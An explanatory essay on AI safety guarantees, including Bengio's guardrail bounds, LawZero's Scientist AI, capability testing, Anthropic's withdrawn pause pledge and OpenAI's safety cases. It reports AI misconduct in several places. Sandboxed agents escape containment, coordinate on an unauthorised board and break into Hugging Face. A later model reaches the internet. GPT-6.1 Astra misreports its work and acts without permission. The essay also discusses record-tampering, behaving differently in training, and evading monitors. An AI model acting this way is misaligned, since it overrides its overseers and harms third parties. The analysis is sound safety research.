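A stronger result drops the assumption of independence. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least likely. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of the theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the worst case over the theories it keeps. With α = 0.05 it keeps sound lines and weak pylons but drops wrong ratings, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. With α = 0.004 it keeps all three.

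Suppose the town will accept a probability δ that the bound fails. The bound then holds at every moment and for every action, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. The proof is short:

1. Take 1 divided by the true theory's probability. As data arrive, this number doesn't rise on average, because the true theory is what generates the data.
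2. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share had more than a one in twenty chance of rising twentyfold, people could expect to profit by buying it and waiting.
3. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior.
4. That is more than α, so the guardrail always keeps the true theory.
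5. The worst case over a set that includes the true theory can't be lower than the true theory's own prediction.

If the true theory had a prior of 0.1 and the town wants 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.005. The guardrail then keeps all three theories and blocks the switch. With α = 0.05 it would permit the switch, but the theorem would support the bound with less than 50 per cent confidence. A cruder bound in the same paper does not rank the theories. It divides the largest product by δ times the prior. Here that gives 0.009/0.005 = 1.8, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

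Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows the true theory's prior. A careful designer would therefore use the smallest prior of any theory worth guarding against. With a thousand equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.00005. Demanding more confidence or considering more theories makes the guardrail more restrictive.

All of this requires the true theory to be on the list. If the real danger is an intruder who has altered the sensor's readings, and none of the theories includes intruders, the guardrail calculates a worst case over three wrong theories and the theorem doesn't apply. Russell's assistance games depend on the designer's prior in the same way. One remedy is to consider a huge range of theories, but a complete theory of everything that affects a town is too large to calculate with. Bengio and colleagues describe finding bounds that need only partial explanations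 as an open problem.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The agent can see the features but has to work out the list from the payouts. Each of the 1,024 possible lists counts as a theory. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold set near the average for the best lever, so pursuing high payouts conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 turns and ends early if the guardrail rejects every lever.

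The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. With α close to 0, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. For larger values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50 per cent chance of setting off an explosion.

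One guardrail used the true list, which a real guardrail would not have. It prevented nearly all explosions when the limit was low, but even this guardrail failed often with a limit of 0.1. A 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

These results show that α matters a great deal, but they don't favour the worst-case rule over the average. The theorem is little help in choosing an α that is both safe and useful. The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, and the computer could update all their probabilities exactly, so the experiment didn't test the assumptions most likely to fail outside a simulation.

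### Over-caution and the mentor

A strict guardrail can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would justify relaxing it. If the town switched off the line and nothing happened, the probability of the wrong-ratings theory would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, because the theory gave that outcome only a one in ten chance. But the guardrail prevents the town from switching off the line, so the probability stays at 1 per cent unless engineers can test the ratings more safely. Bengio and colleagues warn that, under some simple theories, harmless actions may count as harmful no matter how much data arrive. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

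Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed an agent with such a mentor. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, then chooses the plan with the highest score. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 if the switch goes well and 0 if there is a blackout. An agent that is "95 per cent pessimistic" (β = 0.95) keeps only the sound-lines and weak-pylons theories, which cover 99 per cent, so it values the switch at 0.98. At 99.5 per cent, it also keeps the wrong-ratings theory, so it values the switch at 0.1 and prefers any plan with a better worst case.

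Before acting, the agent decides whether to ask its mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor takes over for that step if this estimate beats the agent's own worst case by a randomly chosen margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero. Bengio's guardrail only accepts or rejects actions, and someone else has to decide what happens after a rejection.

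Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never cause certain kinds of event for the first time. For example, if the whole country has never lost power, the agent probably won't cause a nationwide blackout, even if its designers never thought of forbidding one. The guarantee covers events up to a level of complexity that the designers fix in advance. It doesn't prevent ordinary blackouts, which have happened before, and the mentor can still cause a new kind of disaster. Like the later bound, it assumes that a correct model is on the list. The calculations are intractable in general, so the agent is an ideal for designers to approximate.

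### A predictor without goals

An AI that acts as a guardrail on other AIs is of little use if it has goals of its own that it could advance by misreporting risks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI that is meant to avoid this problem. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it.

The proposal centres on a Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also calculates probabilities, but its initial training teaches it which words are likely to come next, so it learns to write what people write, including flattery and lies.

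Two features of the training are meant to prevent this. Before training, a program rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. Measurements and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of who said what and when, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that the Predictor's training doesn't depend on the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger of training without it with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A Predictor rewarded for forecasts that later came true might likewise learn to bring them about. LawZero would score the Predictor only on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data.

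The Predictor then serves as its own guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor's answer is 55 per cent. Before releasing this answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. The estimated risk if the user sees the answer is 30 per cent, so the system withholds it. The same method could be used to assess actions proposed by another company's AI agent.

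### What the 2026 paper proves

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely this training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Their theorem is

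probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the share of dangerous networks in the worst group when random, untrained networks are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous networks in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, and the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in a consequence-invariant training process favours dangerous Predictors, and that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and all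 were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as a rough illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. The same network makes all 10,000 judgements, so a single misconception, such as that flattery is always harmless, could produce thousands of mistakes at once. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find any wouldn't confirm the claim.

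The theorem also bounds something different from the 2024 result, which concerned the risk of a particular action. The theorem doesn't cover harm from deliberate misuse, questions designed to fool the system, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the probabilities that perfect reasoning from the training data would give, so it doesn't count hazards that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues assume that answers that individually pass the guardrail don't together create an unacceptable risk. They haven't yet written the program that would separate facts from claims.

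LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, puts the chance of training a dangerous system at "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. This is accurate if read together with those conditions. LawZero also claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This may be true of training the Predictor, but a guardrail that withholds an accurate answer about a toxin does trade accuracy for safety.

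The 2026 guardrail is also less cautious in one respect than the one in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper. It uses the Predictor's own probability of harm, which approximates the average over theories, so for the switch it would start from 0.0117 instead of 0.9. Any extra caution has to come from a stricter limit.

That limit applies to the increase in the logarithm of the odds, so it is a relative limit. Doubling the odds counts the same whether the risk goes from one in a million to two in a million or from 40 per cent to 57 per cent. A town would probably want to treat these two increases very differently. The calculation also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that the limit needs a separate analysis where doing nothing is risky, as with the overheating line.

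### Who defines harm?

Both guardrail papers treat harm as an event that people specify, possibly in ordinary language. If a phrase such as "serious damage" is ambiguous, the system can assign a probability to each interpretation, just as it does with theories about power lines. Bengio and colleagues don't try to settle what should count as harm. They remark that a definition that held up against a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

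Even if harm is defined well, the system may learn a different definition. Suppose the training records mark each event as harmful or harmless. One theory is that "harmful" means harm occurred, and another is that it means somebody recorded harm. Both theories fit correct records equally well, so no amount of correct data can distinguish them. An agent could then cause harm and hide it by corrupting the records. The 2024 paper's partial solution is to make α small enough that the guardrail keeps both theories. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the worst-case rule can block the first attempt to tamper.

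### From exact inference to a trained network

The theorems of 2020 and 2024 describe exact Bayesian inference, but a real guardrail would be a trained network that approximates it, and small errors in the approximation can change a decision. If the town lowered its limit to 0.01, a guardrail using the exact average of 0.0117 would block the switch. A network that gave the wrong-ratings theory a probability of 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent would calculate about 0.0072 and allow the switch.

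The 2026 paper assumes that, with enough training, the Predictor comes close to the exact answer on nearly all the questions it will face in use, though it may still be overconfident on rare ones. That would matter less if the questions arrived by chance, but an AI agent that needs approval for an action has a reason to search for wording that the guardrail misjudges. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 paper leaves it for later work.

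Bengio and colleagues also respond to the worry that the Predictor might hold information that its answers don't reveal. Their design includes an Explainer, which proposes reasons in plain language for the Predictor to evaluate, so that a hidden plan would either show up in the reasons or make the probabilities inconsistent. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because a network may hold information that is never expressed in words.

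Another objection is that most training data consist of claims that nobody has verified, so the Predictor might never learn to distinguish what is true from what people say. Bengio and colleagues reply that a fact usually explains many people's claims at once, so a system looking for compact explanations should find it. They treat this as an assumption to test by experiment.

As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental study, which didn't test a guardrail. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of openly available language models while the models processed a chosen sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily learn to identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Some such disturbances occur only in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use them to tell that it is being trained. If so, a model could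 behave well in training and differently afterwards.

More evidence may come in 2027, when LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero secured C$300 million from the two governments in September 2026. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes the immediate goal as a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. If LawZero builds the guardrail by adapting an ordinary language model, the 2026 theorem won't automatically apply, because developers train such models on unsorted text and often reward them for pleasing users.

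## Testing for dangerous capabilities and acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, is safe, or calculate a reliable limit on the harm it might do. Developers rely mostly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. Under the simplest rule, the developer goes ahead if the model can't do it. Critics objected in 2023 that this puts the burden on testers to prove danger. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have partly reversed that burden by adding stronger safeguards to several models because they couldn't rule out a danger. But in 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

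### How the tests work

Testers begin with a threat, such as a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. They can't safely let a novice try, so they give the model proxy tasks that call for some of the same skills. In 2025 OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. One proxy was a set of 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. OpenAI put a serious mistake into each procedure, described the failed result and asked the model how to fix the procedure. It compared the model's score with those of 19 scientists with doctorates.

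The testers then try hard to make the model succeed. OpenAI used a version trained to help with any request, along with different prompts and supporting software. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Otherwise, a model that often refused would look less capable than it is.

If the model still fails, the developer treats the threat as absent and proceeds, but the failure may only reflect a problem with the test. ChatGPT agent apparently changed while SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing it. It had been searching the web and running code at length, but then began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and on some tests it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI describes its own test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools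 might reveal more.

Proxy tasks can also give conflicting results. Every model scored below the scientists' median of 42 per cent on the laboratory procedures, but above the average human score of 40 per cent on 350 virology questions. Neither result shows whether a novice could make a weapon.

### Who has to produce the evidence?

In 2023 Anthropic and a testing organisation, ARC Evals, proposed "responsible scaling policies", under which a company tests its models as they become more capable and adds safeguards when the tests reveal certain dangers. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, argues that these policies presume a model is safe until an auditor shows otherwise. Miotti, who works for the campaign group Control AI, first addressed these proposals to the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. He points out that tests that find no danger could rule it out only if testers had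 a complete list of dangerous scenarios and capabilities and a reliable test for each, and they have neither.

Other critics that year repeated the argument that developers know more than outside testers, and added that the possible harm, including human extinction, far outweighs the benefit of getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner.

Miotti overstates his case when he claims that the policies didn't require a company to say whether it would pause. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each danger threshold. This moved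 part of the burden of proof to the company's own staff.

Under the 2024 affirmative safety proposal, developers would have to convince a regulator that their models are safe. Wasil and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence, including evidence about the model's behaviour. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for instance, a novice helps to train a model for a task, and an expert then checks whether it has learned the task or only how to give answers that a novice would believe.

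Other evidence would concern what happens inside the model. A regulator might give the developer 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, though an unknown number had been secretly trained to ignore instructions when the evaluator seems inattentive. The developer would have to find these by examining the models' internal workings. Wasil and colleagues would also consider the developer's training methods, protection against theft, and ability to respond to an emergency.

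In 2024 they knew of no case where this kind of research on a model's internal workings had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety. Miotti concedes that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Under his proposal, every model above a certain level of computing power would therefore be halted by default, and only an international institution could build models above a higher level.

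Borrowing a threshold from another industry also takes care. Miotti writes that a nuclear developer must show a less than 0.1 per cent chance of raising cancer risks for people nearby. Wasil and colleagues explain that the American regulator's 0.1 per cent is instead a fraction of certain other risks that people already face.

Some people replied to the critics that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so requiring one would ban AI development. Others worried that strict rules would slow down careful developers and let a reckless one finish first. Even supporters of such rules disagreed about which regulator to copy. One thought the FDA had kept too many good drugs from patients and preferred aviation, where regulators have a better reputation. The reply was that few people complain about excessive caution in aviation, whereas an AI regulator, like the FDA, would face complaints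 whether it was too strict or too lenient.

Another reply was that detecting deception in a finished model may be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive, because testers must outwit a capable adversary. If so, a regulator that accepted only test results would be asking for the wrong evidence.

One sympathetic reader suggested replacing "burden of proof" with "burden of evidence", since in practice a company would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into looking for problems and found none. "Evidence" better describes what tests can provide, and statistical methods can measure how strong that evidence is.

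### What a thousand clean trials show

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the model never does anything harmful. If it does harm with probability p on each trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, and

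p ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean trials therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 harmful results in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but the trials don't establish that. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the thousand trials consist of 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer each time it attempts a task. The testers have then learned little more than they would from 20 trials, and the upper limit is about 14 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

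OpenAI warns of a related problem in its own statistics: its uncertainty intervals can be too narrow when success rates are near 0 or 100 per cent and there are few attempts. It estimates uncertainty by randomly redrawing from the attempts recorded for each problem and measuring how much the average varies. If every recorded attempt failed, every redraw also gives zero, so the calculation shows no uncertainty.

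The trials also have to resemble the way people will use the model. An attacker can keep trying different wordings, and at a success rate of 0.3 per cent per attempt, a thousand independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording or publish it. Random trials are weak evidence of the success rate among wordings that someone has chosen because they work. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

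### Adding safeguards under uncertainty

In the earlier calculation for releasing a product, with a benefit of 1, a possible loss of 99 and a 5 per cent chance of harm, immediate release was worth −4 and refusal 0. Safeguards provide another option. Suppose that they cost 0.05 and prevent 90 per cent of the loss. Release with safeguards is worth

0.95 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 99 − 0.05 = 0.405

so it is the best of the three, although nobody has shown whether the product is dangerous. But if the safeguards prevent less than about 82 per cent of the loss, refusal is better. A developer that skips the proof about the model therefore needs good evidence about its safeguards.

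Anthropic and OpenAI have made at least four decisions of this kind:

| Model | What nobody had shown | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Whether it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction | Released it with stronger protections against misuse and theft |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Whether it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm | Released it with the safeguards for "High" biological capability |
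| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Whether it could automate serious cyberattacks | Released it with the safeguards for "High" cyber capability |
| Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Whether it could break into many well-defended systems without human help | Paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules |

Anthropic was following its written rule that a model needs stronger protections if it reaches a danger threshold or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic adopted the protections without deciding whether Opus 4 needed them, and it reserved the right to remove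 them if further tests showed that it didn't.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes separate AI programs that read each request and answer to block dangerous biological information. They mainly target "universal jailbreaks", ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic focused on these because making a weapon takes repeated help over a long period, so a single leaked fact matters less. Its testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company says it has remedies. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave its computers, so that stealing something as large as a model would take longer.

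But Anthropic, which bore the burden of proof, also wrote the standard it had to meet. In the same month, it narrowed its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that this danger came from large numbers of users getting around the defences, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That may be right, but a drug company can't rewrite the FDA's requirements while its product is under review.

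OpenAI had mixed evidence about ChatGPT agent. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills. They also thought its mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. OpenAI was cautious because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement looked small compared with the previous model, but a series of them could still push a model past the threshold, so a developer that checked only whether the latest improvement was dangerous might never add safeguards.

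An OpenAI employee said publicly that releasing the agent without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. The online analysis *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical of the security side, because OpenAI's standard is too vague for outsiders to check whether the company meets it. OpenAI soon took the same precaution with its next main model, GPT-5.

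For GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, OpenAI used three "canary" tests. Models had to solve professional hacking puzzles, consistently exploit known types of flaw in web applications, and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the threshold on all three. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out danger, but it doesn't regard the results as proof of danger because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-protected target. Fortune (2026) reports that the safeguards included automated monitoring and a scheme that reserves advanced capabilities for trusted users.

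Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, and OpenAI counted this, together with other evidence, as a reason not to add the safeguards. The burden of proof therefore shifts only after a model has passed the tests, and until then the testers have to find the danger. The difference between passing and missing a threshold can also be very small. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but the two models scored 87 and 90 per cent on the test that measures it. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts, which could easily be chance.

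OpenAI applied the precaution to Astra before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out "Critical" capability, the level above High. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. OpenAI also told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company cited the evidence about Astra as one reason stronger safeguards throughout training had become more urgent.

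More tests confirmed the suspicion in less than four weeks, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections outlined in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model that met the threshold if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI itself decided whether they were.

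### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

A rule that requires safeguards also needs a default for when adequate ones don't exist. Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

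One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gives is a "zone of ambiguity" in the evidence about biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company could add its own safeguards based on this evidence, but it couldn't persuade other companies or governments to act.

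Anthropic had also hoped that governments would require strict safeguards by the time models became more dangerous. Some laws now make developers publish their safety policies, but Anthropic found little progress at the federal level in the United States. The research institute RAND judged that the highest level of protection against theft, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

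Its main argument is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In 2023, some people had made the same objection to strict rules. Anthropic accepts that this situation hasn't arisen yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

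The policy still contains two promises to delay models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them.

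These conditions create their own burden of proof. Anthropic has no duty to delay without good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply. Uncertainty about competitors therefore releases Anthropic from the new pledge, whereas uncertainty about a model's danger counted in favour of caution under the old one.

Anthropic still recommends something close to affirmative safety for the whole industry. It wants every frontier developer to make a strong argument that its models won't cause catastrophes, and it wants independent bodies to decide which arguments are good enough. But it won't commit to meeting that standard alone. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the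 risks are acceptable, and the board must also approve if the decision depends heavily on what competitors are doing. By late May, Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude that if Anthropic can't keep its safety promises, no AI company's promises can be trusted. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, the pressures that a pledge to pause was supposed to withstand.

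The original pledge was weaker than it sounded, though. Miotti had complained that the early policies let a company set aside its own limits if it thought a competitor was creating unacceptable risks. He took this as evidence that voluntary promises couldn't replace regulation, and the 2026 change supports that view.

Whether the change makes disaster more likely depends on how other developers would respond to a pause. They might carry on, as Anthropic fears, or a costly pause by a leading company might persuade governments that the danger is real. Nobody has tested this, because Anthropic never paused under the pledge while its competitors continued.

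The argument from competition also changes the baseline for measuring harm. Suppose five companies have models that could each help the same terrorists build the same weapon. If each company assumes the other four will release their models, its own release adds almost no risk, so all five can justify going ahead. Yet the five releases together create the whole danger when compared with a world in which no company releases its model. Anthropic promises to report a model's total risk even when its own contribution is small, which would at least make the combined danger visible, but a company can publish that figure and still release the model.

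## OpenAI's safety cases for training after the July 2026 incident

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but later that year OpenAI halted parts of its training after agents it was testing broke into another company's computers. On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines that require researchers to explain in writing why a major training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI wants these written explanations to develop into safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry introduced in 1965.

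### How a safety case works

A safety case breaks a claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly on peacetime patrols", into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. An argument explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why together they establish the large one. Someone else then looks for missing hazards and weak steps in the argument. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), the British defence ministry wants each case to cover a particular use in a particular environment. So a case for peacetime patrols wouldn't cover refuelling in the air over a war zone.

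Safety cases often leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found a published template for frontier AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Test results might show that a model failed a set of hacking puzzles, but someone still has to explain why that means it couldn't carry out a new kind of attack.

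Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four types of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). The inability argument is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Dangerous-capability evaluations support this argument only until a model starts passing them. The control argument is that measures around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. The trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even though it could cause a catastrophe. The deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems, so it first needs a convincing case that those systems are trustworthy.

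One case can combine several types. Suppose a company plans two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The model will repair faulty programs in a sandbox, a computing environment that is cut off from the outside world. The main claim is that the run won't damage anyone else's computers. For the claim to be false, three things would have to go wrong:

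| What would have to go wrong | Estimated chance | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tries to leave the sandbox | 10 per cent | Reviewers checked the tasks and the scoring | Reviewers may have missed a task that rewards cheating |
| The attempt succeeds | 5 per cent | Hackers attacked the sandbox for a month and failed | The model may try something the hackers didn't |
| Staff don't stop the model in time | 10 per cent | The monitor caught 90 of 100 staged escapes | A model that really escapes may be harder to catch |

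Multiplying the three gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The last estimate is the weakest because the monitor scored 90 per cent on escapes staged by people, whereas a model that gets out of a sandbox that professional hackers couldn't break is probably unusually capable. The safety case depends on the chance of catching that model, which nobody has measured. If staff would fail to stop it 60 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.003, or about 1 in 333. The total can be wrong by a factor of six even if the estimate for each step looks reasonable, because the steps aren't independent.

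### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack, running about 1,200 of them in sandboxes meant to isolate them. METR, the testing organisation formerly known as ARC Evals, reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

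The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

If OpenAI had written a safety case for this test, it would have depended heavily on the second step in the table. The sandbox failed, and no one stopped the agents afterwards, although there was plenty of time. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an improved monitoring system, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems.

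The replay is weak evidence about future attacks, since OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning about the attack being replayed. An unplanned test came in September, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitor worked, but the sandbox had failed again, two months after its first failure. This one detection doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many escapes the monitor has missed.

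In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI accepts that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually attack the sandboxes, and monitors every internal use of a frontier model that involves tools.

### The pauses

OpenAI's first pause after the incident applied to running existing models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. OpenAI later provided a more limited way to run code and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

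OpenAI also announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. By 18 August, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and the model's behaviour. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

The September escape led to a broader pause. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after the agent used its internet access to query a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, covers the resumption of frontier training and the new defences. OpenAI had used its own models to attack those defences. The findings concern escapes from hardened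 virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose training it had not paused. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

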